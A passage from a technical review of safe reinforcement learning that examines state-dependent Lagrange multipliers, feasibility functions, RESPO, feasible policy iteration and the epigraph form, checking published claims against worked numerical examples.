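*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety value without a multiplier. It flips the sign, so that a non-negative value means safe, and caps the estimated future reward at the current policy's safety value. Rao and colleagues train the safety critic faster than the combined one and report near-zero violations in tests with adversarial disturbances. Because the cap compares a safety margin with a sum of rewards, the two need comparable scales, so they build a scaling function into the margin. This makes the tradeoff between reward and safety, which a learned multiplier would otherwise set, partly a design choice.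 The safe set also comes from the discounted equation, so it is exact only as γ → 1.

### Conditions behind the guarantees

The first guarantee of Yu and colleagues, described earlier, applies only if the starting states cover the whole feasible region. It then follows directly from the definitions, so the hard part is meeting that condition. In their drone task, runs begin with a vertical speed of at most 1.5 m/s. A drone at mid-height climbing at 2 m/s would rise only about 0.2 m with its motors off, so that state is almost certainly feasible, but no run starts there. Training may still include such states if the policy reaches them later in a run, because it samples from the replay buffer.

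A second theorem states that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. It assumes that

- the numbers of states and actions are finite, and every run ends within a bounded time;
- some policy meets the constraint at every feasible starting state;
- the networks are smooth in a precise sense;
- the step sizes shrink at suitable rates, with the policy's becoming negligible relative to the critics' and the multiplier's negligible relative to the policy's.

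With step sizes ordered this way, each part of the system can be updated as if the slower parts were fixed. The critics evaluate the current policy before it changes much, and the policy adjusts to the current multipliers before they change much.

An appendix lists where practice departs from the proof. The states are continuous, and whether a general neural network is smooth enough is an open question. The proof keeps the parameters inside a bounded set, but the implementation clips gradients instead, which limits each step without confining the parameters to a fixed region. The policy samples its actions during training and uses its average action in tests.

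Yu and colleagues say they keep the three learning rates in the order the theorem requires, but the rates in their hyperparameter tables match its conditions only loosely. In RAC, the multiplier's rate starts at 3% of the policy's and ends at 10%, whereas the theorem requires this ratio to shrink to zero. RAC's critics and policy finish at the same rate, although the policy updates only every fourth step. In RCO, the critics and policy have equal rates throughout.

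The proof also has to rule out a multiplier that settles at its cap, λ_max. If λ(s) does so in a feasible state, the policy can still violate the constraint there, because the penalty cannot increase further. The result is then a saddle point of the capped problem but not a solution of the constrained problem.

### Three tests

The first test uses a double integrator, for which the correct feasible region is known. The agent pushes a point left or right along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and must keep its position and velocity between −5 and 5. A point moving right at speed v needs a distance of v² to stop, so at speed 2 it can stay within the limits only from positions up to 1. The region that the learned policy keeps safe closely matched the one from a numerical solver, while a planning controller with a barrier constraint had a smaller region. Yu and colleagues show the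 match in a plot and report no error measure, but a large shift from discounting would have been visible.

In the second test, a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor is rewarded for following a circle with a radius of 1 m, centred at a height of 1 m, but must stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5 m. Two thirds of the circle lies outside that band, so reward and safety conflict there. All the methods build on soft actor-critic, and the results are averages over five training runs.

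- RAC ended with no violations and tracked the circle closely wherever the band allowed.
- The version with a barrier condition also had no violations, but it tracked badly because it only moved horizontally.
- A safety-index version flew above the upper limit.
- The scalar-multiplier version and one with a fixed penalty in the reward earned higher returns with many violations.

This comparison isolates the effect of the constraint better than the 2021 tests of feasible actor-critic did, because every method uses the same base algorithm. The baselines may still have been at a disadvantage. The hyperparameter table lists only one barrier setting, μ = 0.1. If ḣ is in metres per second, a drone at mid-height can then approach the limit at no more than 0.05 m/s and takes about seven seconds to halve the remaining distance. That alone could explain the horizontal flight. The table also lists no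 cost threshold for the scalar-multiplier version, so it is unclear how much violation that version was allowed.

The test runs also covered little of the feasible region. They began from four positions, all at rest and all safe to hover in. Zero violations in these runs do not show that the policy is safe from fast or tilted states, where the reachability value differs most from h. Yu and colleagues plot slices of the learned region for drones that climb or descend at 1 m/s, and these slices correctly exclude states close to the limit with a velocity towards it. But they check the slices against physical intuition, not test flights from those states.

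The third test uses Safety Gym, where a point robot, a car and a four-legged robot move to goals around hazards or pillars. The agent receives only sensor readings, 76 numbers in the first two tasks and 112 in the last. RCO had the lowest violation rates of the constrained methods, and its return was comparable to theirs or better. The methods with energy functions oscillated around zero violations. The theory fits this setting less well, because two different situations can produce the same readings and then get the same value.

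These results describe trained policies, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method causes more violations early in training. The learning curves for both the quadrotor and Safety Gym tests show this. They attribute it to the agent exploring the boundary of the feasible region instead of staying well inside it. The critic's estimate of that boundary is poor at first, and the discounted version errs on the unsafe side even after converging. For a robot that learns in the real world, these early violations would be real collisions. Yu and colleagues suggest model-based methods as one possible way to reduce them.

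## Growing multipliers as a sign that a state cannot be made safe

Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier because it would otherwise grow without bound at infeasible states, where no policy can meet the limit. A year earlier, Ma and colleagues had used this growth to identify infeasible states. If the multiplier grows without bound only at those states, a trained multiplier network also maps the feasible region. Ma and colleagues write that no earlier reinforcement learning method had provided such a map.

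### Why the multiplier diverges

Suppose that at some state, every policy exceeds the cost limit by at least δ. Each dual ascent update with step size α then raises that state's multiplier by at least αδ, so after k updates it has risen by at least kαδ. At a feasible state, a high enough multiplier normally brings the cost down to the limit and then stops rising.

Ma and colleagues prove that the multiplier diverges at an infeasible state by noting that its gradient there is always positive. The argument also needs the fixed margin δ, because infinitely many increases can have a finite sum if they shrink quickly enough. It treats each state separately, but in a network all states share parameters, so training on other states can lower the multiplier at an infeasible state.

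The result is older for average constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that an infeasible problem has a multiplier of infinite size. A diverging scalar multiplier shows only that no policy meets the average limit, while a multiplier function could also show which states cause the problem.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, study a setting where the argument is exact. They limit the probability that a system ever leaves a safe set, keep a separate multiplier for each starting state, and solve the policy step with a known model. The multiplier grows without bound at starting states from which every policy exceeds the risk limit. They also prove that where the multiplier converges to a finite value, the resulting policy meets the limit. They therefore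 define the feasible region as the set of starting states with a finite multiplier.

The converse, that every feasible start state has a finite multiplier, can fail when the state has no slack. Suppose the cost is u², the limit is zero and the reward is −(u − 3)². The state is feasible because the action u = 0 meets the limit. But for any finite λ, the action that minimises the Lagrangian is 3/(1 + λ), which is above zero, so it still violates the constraint and the multiplier grows without bound.

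### The three-way reading

Ma and colleagues combine the divergence with complementary slackness and read the multiplier as follows:

- zero: the state is inside the feasible region;
- finite and positive: the state is on its boundary;
- infinite: the state is infeasible.

Ganai and colleagues repeat the distinction between finite and infinite multipliers in their survey.

An earlier section showed that the second line fails in the one-step example, where starts well inside the feasible region have positive multipliers.

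The third line is the useful one for safety, but multipliers stay finite in training, so someone has to choose a threshold and treat every multiplier above it as infinite.

### Testing a threshold on the one-step example

The one-step example has the reward −(u − 3)², the cost u + s² and the limit 2, with u ≥ 0. If the starts extend beyond |s| = 1, those with |s| above √2, or about 1.414, are infeasible, because even the lowest-cost action, u = 0, has a cost of s², which exceeds the limit.

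With a step size of 0.1 and a separate multiplier for each start, dual ascent from zero gives the following values.

| Start | Lowest possible cost | Feasible | λ after 100 updates | λ after 1,000 | λ after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 | yes | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| s = 1 | 1 | yes | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| s = 1.40 | 1.96 | yes | 5.88 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| s = 1.42 | 2.016 | no | 6.00 | 7.47 | 22.2 |
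| s = 2 | 4 | no | 22.4 | 202 | 2,002 |

Once λ reaches 6, the action is zero and the policy cannot shrink it further. From then on the multiplier rises by 0.1 × (s² − 2) per update, which is 0.2 at s = 2 and 0.00164 at s = 1.42. The multiplier passes 20 after 88 updates at s = 2 and after about 8,600 at s = 1.42.

In this example, no feasible start has a multiplier above 6, so a threshold of 20 never flags a feasible start as infeasible. After 1,000 updates, it still misses infeasible starts near the boundary, with |s| between 1.414 and about 1.466. After 10,000 updates, it misses only those up to about 1.419. A threshold of 6.5 would catch s = 1.42 after about 400 updates, but choosing it requires knowing that feasible starts have multipliers of at most 6.

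The shrinking step sizes that convergence proofs usually require make the separation slower still. Cordiano and colleagues, for instance, require steps whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/k. With steps of 1/k, the multiplier after a million updates is about 32 at s = 2 but only 6.07 at s = 1.42, compared with 5.92 at the feasible start s = 1.40.

A fixed threshold can also flag a feasible state before an infeasible one. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier of the feasible state with cost u² and limit zero passes the threshold of 20 after about 3,400 updates, long before the multiplier at the infeasible start s = 1.42 does.

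### Growth rates and bounds

At an infeasible start, the multiplier's increase per update settles at a constant, while at the feasible state without slack it shrinks towards zero. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a related result for a different algorithm and for constraints on how often a policy visits each state and action. When no policy meets the constraints, the algorithm's iterates diverge, but the difference between successive iterates converges to a fixed vector, which is the smallest shift of the constraints that would make the problem solvable.

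The one-step example behaves the same way. Dividing the multiplier's final increase per update by the step size gives 2 at s = 2 and 0.0164 at s = 1.42, exactly the amounts by which the limit would have to rise for those starting states. The growth rate therefore measures how badly a state fails, which a threshold on the multiplier's level does not. But measuring a rate as small as 0.0164 would require very accurate cost estimates.

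The value of the Lagrangian gives a faster test. For any multiplier λ, the minimum of (u − 3)² + λ(u + s² − 2) over all actions u is a lower bound on the loss (u − 3)² of every action that meets the limit. A feasible start always has an action that meets the limit with a loss of at most 9, the loss at u = 0, so a start whose bound exceeds 9 is infeasible. At s = 1.42, the bound exceeds 9 after 45 updates, when λ is only about 5.4. At s = 1.40, it never exceeds 8.76.

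This test is much harder to apply to a full-size task. It needs a policy that minimises the Lagrangian, since any other policy gives too high a value and can cause false alarms. It also needs an upper bound on how much reward the agent can lose by behaving safely. If that bound is loose, the multiplier has to grow much further before the test can flag a state.

### Where the threshold of 2 came from

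Ma and colleagues used a threshold of 2 in their Safety Gym tasks to separate finite multipliers from infinite ones. The stationarity condition suggests that a finite multiplier should be about as large as the ratio of the reward gradient to the cost gradient, so they set the threshold to the average size of the reward gradient divided by the average size of the cost gradient. They call this the simplest choice and leave a better design to future work.

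The threshold has to exceed the largest finite multiplier, but a ratio of averages estimates a typical one. In the one-step example with starts between −1 and 1, the reward gradient at the optimum equals λ(s) and the cost gradient is 1, so the ratio is the average multiplier, 8/3. Every start is feasible, but 42% of them have a larger multiplier, and the rule would label those starts infeasible. States where the limit does not bind lower the ratio further, because their reward gradient is close to zero at the optimum.

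The right threshold also depends on the scale of the reward. With a threshold of 2, every start in the example except s = 0 would count as infeasible. If the reward is multiplied by 0.2, the finite multipliers fall from between 2 and 6 to between 0.4 and 1.2, and no feasible start would count as infeasible at the same threshold. Ma and colleagues scaled rewards by 0.2 in their speed-limit tasks and by 1 in Safety Gym, so a threshold from one group of tasks would not carry over to the other.

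Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, correctly require the cap on the multiplier to be larger than the optimal multiplier at every state that has a safe action. In the one-step example, the cap must be above 6. In a real task nobody knows before training how large the cap must be, and an earlier section gave an example where a feasible state needs a multiplier of 400. The constraint in the 2021 paper limits the next value of a safety index, so a diverging multiplier means that no action meets that one-step condition. This can happen at a safe state if the index is badly chosen.

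### Frames from two episodes

The evidence in the 2021 paper is one episode from Point-Button and one from Car-Goal, with three frames from each. Each frame shows the time step, the cost value and the multiplier.

In the first Point-Button frame, the multiplier is above 2, and the agent turns and waits for a moving block to pass. Ma and colleagues label this state infeasible. When the block moves away, the multiplier drops quickly to a finite value while the agent goes around fixed obstacles, then reaches zero as the agent drives straight to its destination. In the Car-Goal frames, the multiplier goes from a finite value while the agent steers around obstacles to zero on a clear path.

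The multiplier is therefore higher in frames that look more dangerous, but this does not show that the first state is infeasible. Under the paper's definition, a state is infeasible only if every policy from it has an expected discounted cost above 10. As the first section showed, ten dangerous steps in a row stay within that limit. If the agent can wait for the block while taking at most ten dangerous steps and then avoid danger, the state is feasible, and its multiplier is large but finite.

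Six frames chosen for illustration also cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Ma and colleagues could have tested the multipliers on the braking car, whose feasible region is known exactly, but they report no multiplier map for it.

### Heatmaps from 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared two multiplier networks by plotting their outputs over the agent's position at several speeds. One is their reimplementation of the plain network from feasible actor-critic. The other is their own network, trained with a more stable procedure described in a later section.

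In the Goal task, where the agent must avoid obstacles on its way to a target, Zhang and colleagues' network separates the obstacles from the free space. The region of high multipliers around each obstacle grows with the agent's speed, as its braking distance does. In the Circle task, the agent must follow a circular path without leaving a bounded area. The map of multipliers is symmetric when the agent is stationary. When the agent moves east, the high values shift to the right-hand side, mostly to the lower right, where they expect the counter-clockwise path to add to the danger.

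In the Goal task, the plain network does not clearly separate safe from dangerous positions, and at high speed it outputs nearly the same high value at every position. Someone who used it as a feasibility map would conclude that a fast agent cannot be kept safe anywhere. Zhang and colleagues also report that it misses the effect of speed in the Circle task. Very high speeds were rare in training, so both networks had to extrapolate there, and the plain network did so poorly while the other gave sensible results.

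This weakens the 2021 claim, but Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit to 0.1, whereas the 2021 Safety Gym tasks used 10. With a limit of 0.1, multipliers fall very slowly. If a state's cost value is 5 at one plain dual ascent update, it takes 49 later updates with zero cost to undo the increase in its multiplier. The plain network may therefore look worse at a limit of 0.1 than it would at 10.

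In the better heatmaps, the multipliers inside the obstacles fall as speed increases, which does not fit the three-way reading. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the shorter time the agent needs to get out. But a state inside an obstacle already has a cost of 1 under every policy, ten times the limit, so all these states are infeasible and in theory all their multipliers diverge. The multipliers differ because, as in the one-step example, they grow more slowly at infeasible states with smaller violations. After finite training, they are therefore larger at infeasible states with larger violations, and they do not jump sharply at the boundary.

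Zhang and colleagues call their multipliers well calibrated, but their evidence is visual. One could check the calibration numerically by starting many runs from each position and speed, counting the violations, and comparing the counts with the network's output.

### Other influences on the multiplier

Reward scale and the cost limit are not the only things besides feasibility that change a multiplier.

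- **Visits.** If the start s = 2 appears in only one update in a thousand, its multiplier needs about 88,000 updates to pass 20. A low multiplier can simply mean that training rarely reached the state.
- **Critic error.** The feasible start s = 1.40 can stay below the limit by only 0.04. If the critic overestimates its cost by 0.05, the multiplier diverges. An underestimate of 0.05 at s = 1.42 keeps the multiplier of an infeasible start finite. More training does not correct either mistake.
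- **Neighbouring states.** Zhang and colleagues name the spread of high outputs to nearby states as a cause of excessive penalties in safe areas close to hazards.
- **Early policies.** A multiplier that rises early in training may only reflect a poor policy, like the early ones in the braking experiments of Yang and colleagues. With a cost limit of zero, it never comes down again.
- **The optimiser.** Ma and colleagues train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The speed of growth then reflects the size of the violation only loosely.
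- **Caps.** A capped multiplier looks the same at every infeasible state, and also at any feasible state whose optimal multiplier exceeds the cap.

### What the multiplier adds to the cost value

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on the cost value alone. A constraint is active when the cost value exactly equals the limit, and learned critics are rarely accurate enough to detect this. A cost value above the limit also does not show whether a better policy could bring it down.

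The second reason is sound. In the one-step example, the cost at s = 1 is 4 before training because the agent takes u = 3. The cost at s = 2 is also 4, but under the safest action, so only the cost at s = 1 can be reduced. The multiplier distinguishes the two states, since it is zero at s = 1 and already above 6 at s = 2.

But the multiplier gets all its information from the cost critic. Unless it has touched zero or a cap, a separate multiplier equals its initial value plus the step size times the sum of all past violations that the critic estimated. This sum averages out random errors, which makes it better than a single estimate, but it keeps any systematic error.

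The multiplier's advantage over the cost also depends on timing. It is greatest during training, when the policy has responded to the penalty at some states but not yet at others. After 100 updates, the cost is about 2.018 at both s = 1.40 and s = 1.42, and the multipliers are also close, at 5.88 and 6.00. After 1,000 updates, the multipliers are 5.92 and 7.47, but the costs also differ, at 2.000 and 2.016. Once the policy has converged, a cost above the limit is enough to identify the infeasible states.

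A critic for the safest possible policy would show more directly whether a state can be made safe, because it estimates the lowest cost that any policy can achieve from that state. In the example, this cost is 1 at s = 1 and 4 at s = 2, regardless of the reward or the step size. The critic requires an extra network, but so does the multiplier. In 2022, Yu and colleagues, including Ma, used the sign of the reachability value instead of the multiplier to identify the region that the learned policy keeps safe.

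The multiplier shows how much reward a slightly looser limit would gain at each state, which no cost critic can provide.

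## Objectives that treat infeasible states separately

The multipliers in the previous section diverge because feasible and infeasible states share one Lagrangian during training. Since 2023, several methods have instead estimated feasibility with a separate network or removed the multiplier from the problem.

### Feasibility functions

The January 2026 version of the tutorial by Yang and colleagues gives a general account of such estimates. A feasibility function F assigns each state a number, and the states with F(s) ≤ 0 form a region where some policy can keep the agent safe. There are two ways to build a feasibility function.

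Barrier functions and safety indices describe a region that the agent can always choose to stay inside. They give strict guarantees, but they suit small systems with known dynamics and often cover only part of the feasible region.

The other way is to combine all future constraints into one number. Examples are cost value functions, reachability value functions, and the constraint decay function, F(s) = γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. At γ = 0.99, a violation ten steps away gives 0.90, and a path that stays safe forever gives 0. An algorithm can learn these functions from experience without a model, and in theory they can recover the whole feasible region. With neural networks, approximation errors remove the strict guarantee.

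The tutorial also distinguishes two kinds of feasible state. A state is initially feasible if some policy meets the training constraint there. It is endlessly feasible if every such policy keeps the agent out of states where the constraint has no solution. Under the constraint "no collision in the next 0.1 seconds", a car travelling at 20 m/s, 3 m from an obstacle, is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible. When designers make the training constraint weaker than the real one, the set of initially feasible states grows or stays the same, and the set of endlessly feasible states shrinks or stays the same. A valid feasibility function makes the two sets equal.

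An algorithm can apply a compressed constraint to the policy it is currently optimising, as Ma and colleagues and Yu and colleagues do with their multipliers. In theory, this allows the largest possible region from the start. The algorithm can instead keep F fixed from the previous policy and require the next state to satisfy F(s′) ≤ 0. The new policy must then stay inside the old policy's region, but checking an action takes only one evaluation of F.

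### RESPO

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called RESPO. It learns a reachability estimation function φ^π(s), the probability that a run of policy π from s contains at least one violation:

φ^π(s) = 1 if s is itself a violation, and otherwise the average of φ^π(s′) over next states.

This also works in random environments. The reachability critic counted the earlier example with a 10% chance of a violation as safe, but the reachability estimation function gives it a value of 0.1.

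Let φ*(s) be this probability under the safest policy, which Ganai and colleagues define as the policy with the lowest expected cost. RESPO maximises the average over starting states of

(1 − φ*(s)) V^π(s) − φ*(s) V_c^π(s),

subject to V_c^π(s) = 0 at feasible starts. In a deterministic environment φ* is either 0 or 1, so the policy maximises reward safely from feasible states and minimises total cost from all others. In a random environment φ* mixes the two goals.

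When outcomes are random, this definition can make φ* higher than the lowest achievable probability of a violation. Suppose one policy always causes a single violation, and another has a 10% chance of causing 50 and otherwise causes none. Their expected numbers of violations are 1 and 5, so the first policy counts as the safest and φ* is 1, although the second policy has only a 0.1 probability of any violation.

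Minimising total cost also encourages the agent to return to the feasible region, which minimising the worst violation does not. Ganai and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment the least-cost policy returns whenever some policy can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. Suppose returning takes 50 steps that each cost 1, while staying outside costs 1 every tenth step forever. At γ = 0.99, returning costs about 39.5 and staying outside about 9.5, so the least-cost policy stays outside. At γ = 0.999, returning costs about 48.8 and staying outside about 99.4, so it returns.

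They demonstrated this on the double integrator, which Yu and colleagues had also used. From a safe but infeasible start, RESPO returned to the feasible region, but the reachability-constrained method of Yu and colleagues did not. The test favoured RESPO because the constraint signal was 1 outside the limits and 0 inside. The worst violation is then 1 on every path that leaves the limits, so the reachability value is the same for small and large excursions.

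### RESPO's scalar multiplier

RESPO's multiplier is a scalar, and the state-dependence comes from p(s), the network's estimate of φ*. The policy minimises the average of

(1 − p(s)) [−V^π(s) + λ V_c^π(s)] + p(s) V_c^π(s).

Dividing the objective by 1 − p(s) gives one unit of cost a weight of λ + p/(1 − p) relative to one unit of reward. With λ = 2, this weight is 2 at p = 0, 11 at p = 0.9 and 101 at p = 0.99. At p = 1 the reward drops out, so the policy minimises cost however small λ is. The multiplier update is also scaled by 1 − p(s), so a state with p = 1 no longer increases λ.

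The multiplier λ can still grow too large, so the algorithm caps it. Because the cost limit is zero, λ can never fall, and it keeps rising at states where every policy has some chance of a violation, but not certainty. The network also learns a discounted probability, which in a deterministic environment is the constraint decay function γ^N for a violation N steps away. At γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to reach a violation in 69 steps has p ≈ 0.5, so it counts as half feasible.

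RESPO depends on an accurate p, but p is estimated from runs of the current policy, which may not be the safest one. Ganai and colleagues argue that training corrects errors in p. If p is too high at a feasible state, the policy there prioritizes safety, its runs stop violating the constraint, and p falls. This correction requires p to be updated more slowly than the policy and faster than the multiplier. In their experiments, the initial learning rates for the policy, p and the multiplier were 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00005. All three fell linearly to zero, which keeps their ratios constant, but the convergence proof requires the ratios to shrink to zero.

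The proof also needs a large cap on λ. Ganai and colleagues give a formula for a cap that is large enough: the largest possible return divided by the smallest possible change in weighted cost. For runs of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and costs that differ by at least 1, this gives about 2.3 million, even when nothing is random. The guarantee therefore has little bearing on training with a multiplier of ordinary size.

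### RESPO's benchmark results

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven constrained methods on six simulated tasks, with five seeds each. They report the results mainly as learning curves.

| Task | RESPO's return among constrained methods | RESPO's violations |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Goal | Highest | Not zero, but in a range they call acceptable |
| Point-Button | Slightly below the reachability-constrained method | Less than a third of that method's |
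| BallRun | Highest or among the highest | Almost zero |
| DroneCircle, with 5% noise | Below PPO-Lagrangian | Almost zero |
| HalfCheetah | Highest | Zero |
| Reacher | "Decent" | Second lowest |

Some baselines had a positive cost threshold, so their violations were partly intended. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, settled near its threshold in Car-Goal and Point-Button.

Feasible actor-critic earned very little reward in the two Safety Gym tasks, and its average multiplier grew to nine times RESPO's. Ganai and colleagues had set its cost limit to zero, so the result shows that a multiplier network works poorly with that limit, but not how the original version with a positive limit would have done.

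PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero is a closer control for RESPO, since both use that limit and a scalar multiplier. Its return was close to zero, which suggests that p provides most of RESPO's advantage. A version of RESPO that kept p but constrained the worst violation had high costs. Raising or lowering the learning rate of p by a factor of ten roughly halved the return, and a factor of 100 reduced it to almost nothing. In both cases violations generally stayed the same or fell, so a badly trained p made the agent too cautious.

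The weighting can also rank constraints. In one test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel without hitting the wall, while keeping more than 0.5 m apart and preferably less than 0.8 m. Ganai and colleagues learned one p for the wall and another for the minimum distance, and multiplied every term except the wall's cost by one minus the wall's p. The drones avoided the wall and briefly broke the distance limits at the tunnel. With all three baselines, the drones hit the wall.

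### Feasible policy iteration

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object to the Lagrangian for two reasons. It requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem after each multiplier update, and it promises nothing about the policies along the way. Their method has no multiplier. Each round evaluates the current policy's reward, computes its feasibility function F, and then updates the policy by region:

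- inside the current feasible region, choose the action with the highest value among those that keep the next state in the region;
- outside it, choose the action whose next state has the lowest F.

The braking car example shows how the region grows. Braking at 2.5 m/s² keeps the car safe if x ≥ v²/5, so a car at 20 m/s with 79 m left is just outside the region. Braking at 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds brings it to 19.5 m/s with 77.0 m left. The old policy needs only 76.1 m to stop from that speed, so this next state is inside the old region. The updated policy therefore brakes at 5 m/s² in the starting state, which joins the region.

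Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks and that the value never falls at any state inside it. The largest error in F after k rounds is at most γ^k times the initial error. The value converges at the same rate, but only to the best value achievable without leaving the initial policy's region. The theorem also applies from any later policy, whose region is larger. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions and exact calculations.

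The choice of feasibility function determines what happens when a violation is unavoidable, but it does not affect the final feasible region or the behaviour inside it. Suppose there are three possible paths from an infeasible state, with γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per violating step.

| Path | Worst violation | Total discounted cost | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of 0.5 at step 5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
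| 50 violations of 0.2 from step 5 | 0.2 | 37.6 | 0.95 |
| Violations of 1 from step 40 onwards | 1 | 66.9 | 0.67 |

Yu and colleagues' objective selects the path with 50 small violations, and RESPO selects the path with the single violation. Feasible policy iteration with the constraint decay function selects the path that delays the first violation longest, which is the worst path on both other measures.

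### The region boundary in a neural network

For continuous tasks, Yang and colleagues combine the method with soft actor-critic. A network G(s, a) estimates the constraint decay function after an action, and any action with G below 0.1 counts as feasible. At γ = 0.99, an action therefore counts as feasible if the violation it leads to is more than about 229 steps away. That is 23 seconds with steps of 0.1 seconds, which is long enough for the braking car, but only 2.3 seconds with steps of 0.01 seconds. With the shorter steps, the car at 20 m/s with 39 m left would have G ≈ 0.03 and count as feasible, even though it hits the obstacle after 3.4 seconds of full braking.

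For actions that count as feasible, the policy loss includes a barrier term, −(1/t) log(0.1 − G), which rises steeply as G approaches 0.1. The parameter t starts at 1 and grows by 10% every 10,000 updates. For other actions, the loss is G alone.

The slope of the barrier loss with respect to G, 1/(t(0.1 − G)), acts as a state-dependent multiplier λ(s). At t = 1, it is 10 for G = 0 and 100 for G = 0.09. The algorithm computes it afresh from the current estimate of G, so past violations do not accumulate in it, and errors in the estimate affect it immediately. If G is really 0.09 and the network outputs 0.07, the multiplier falls from 100 to 33. An error that moves the estimate across 0.1 changes which objective applies.

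Yang and colleagues ran tests on four control tasks, starting from a grid of feasible states, with three seeds. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs with a violation and, in brackets, the return. A return of 0 matches a long-horizon planning controller, and −1 matches a random policy.

| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 (−0.01) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.10) | 0 (−0.03) |
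| Soft actor-critic, scalar multiplier | 0 (−0.20) | 0 (−0.22) | 0 (−0.59) | 8.9 (−5.81) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 (−1.54) | 8.7 (−0.36) | 2.9 (−0.62) | 100 (−94.34) |
| CPO | 4.2 (0.17) | 100 (−17.56) | 0 (−0.04) | 0 (−0.06) |

The scalar-multiplier version of soft actor-critic is the fairest comparison because it shares the base algorithm. It was as safe as feasible policy iteration on three tasks, and the gap in return there was small except on the pendulum, where its results varied widely between seeds. The reported percentages are consistent with grids of only 23 or 24 starting states in the first three tasks, so zero violations there is weak evidence about the whole region. On four Safety Gym tasks, feasible policy iteration kept violations near zero, with returns comparable to or higher than the baselines'. None of the baselines had a multiplier network, but a 2026 comparison in a later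 section includes both kinds of method.

### The epigraph form

In 2023, Oswin So and Chuchu Fan replaced the multiplier with an auxiliary variable z, a budget for the total loss, in tasks where a system must settle in a goal region while avoiding unsafe states. They used this standard rewriting of constrained problems, called the epigraph form, to avoid the instability of saddle-point training, in which the policy lowers the Lagrangian while the multiplier raises it.

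Let L^π(s) be the expected loss, such as negative reward, and V_h^π(s) the worst future violation. For a fixed z, the inner problem is

W(s, z) = the minimum over π of max{ V_h^π(s), L^π(s) − z }.

If W(s, z) ≤ 0, some policy is safe and has a loss of at most z. The outer problem finds the smallest such z, which is the lowest loss any safe policy can achieve. The argument does not require convexity, so there is no duality gap. In the earlier example with a deterministic choice between a risky and a safe action, dual ascent could not converge, but the epigraph form selects the safe action.

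In the one-step example, the loss is (u − 3)² and the violation is u + s² − 2. At s = 1, the best safe action is u = 1 with a loss of 4, so the correct budget is z = 4. With z = 3, the inner problem's solution is u ≈ 1.21, which exceeds the limit by 0.21. With z = 5, the solution is u ≈ 0.81, which is safe but has a loss of 4.81. At the infeasible start s = 2, W is at least 2 for every z, so the outer problem has no solution, but any budget of 7 or more gives the safest action, u = 0. An algorithm can therefore fall back on the largest budget it allows without any variable diverging.

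Policy updates also stay moderate in size. The inner objective is the larger of its two terms, so the violation's gradient never has a weight above 1, whereas a Lagrangian with a multiplier of 400 multiplies that gradient by 400.

In multi-step tasks, the remaining budget z changes as the agent incurs losses, so the policy needs z as an extra input and training has to cover a range of budgets. The agent needs an accurate estimate of W near zero to choose its initial budget. If the estimate is 0.05 too low, the chosen policy can exceed the limit by up to 0.05, and if it is too high, the agent gives up reward. The 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues lists So and Fan's method as model-free and designed for deterministic systems. The method's largest test was a simulated F16 fighter jet with 17 state variables.

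## Learning a safety certificate together with the policy

The multiplier networks described so far weight long-run quantities, such as the sum of future costs or the worst future violation, which a critic has to learn from delayed feedback. A method can keep the multiplier network but constrain only the next state if the agent has a safety certificate, a function of the state whose value one step ahead shows whether the agent can stay safe from there on. In 2021, Ma and colleagues extended feasible actor-critic to learn such a certificate together with the policy. Their algorithm, FAC-SIS (SIS stands for safety index synthesis), was published at a conference in 2022.

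### Energy functions and the one-step condition

The certificate in FAC-SIS is a safety index φ, the energy-like function from the first section. The agent's action must lead to a next state s′ with

φ(s′) ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0},

where η ≥ 0 sets how fast the energy has to fall. When φ is well above zero, it must drop by at least η per step. When it is at or below zero, it only has to stay there.

Unlike the safety index condition, the condition for a control barrier function also limits how fast the agent may approach the boundary from inside the safe region (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024, *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The safety index condition would therefore accept the coasting car from the first section, which the barrier condition rejected.

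As with a barrier function, the guarantee holds only if the index is valid. Here that means every state, not just those with φ ≤ 0, has an action that meets the condition.

For collision avoidance, the obvious index is φ₀ = d_min − d, where d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. This index is usually invalid, as in the braking-car example, because a robot's motors change its speed first and its position only later. In 2014, Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka therefore proposed adding the rate of change of φ₀ to the index, and higher derivatives if necessary. They showed that such an index always leaves a safe action available if the control force is unlimited. Real motors and brakes have limits, so the weights on the derivatives must suit the machine's limits.

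### A robot 0.9 metres from a hazard

FAC-SIS uses an index with three adjustable numbers, σ, n and k:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k × (rate of change of d).

Suppose a robot must stay 0.3 m from the centre of a hazard. It is 0.9 m away and drives straight at the hazard at 1 m/s, so d changes at a rate of −1. The plain index φ₀ is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, which looks safe. Ma and colleagues also tested a hand-made index with σ = 0.3, n = 2 and k = 1. It gives

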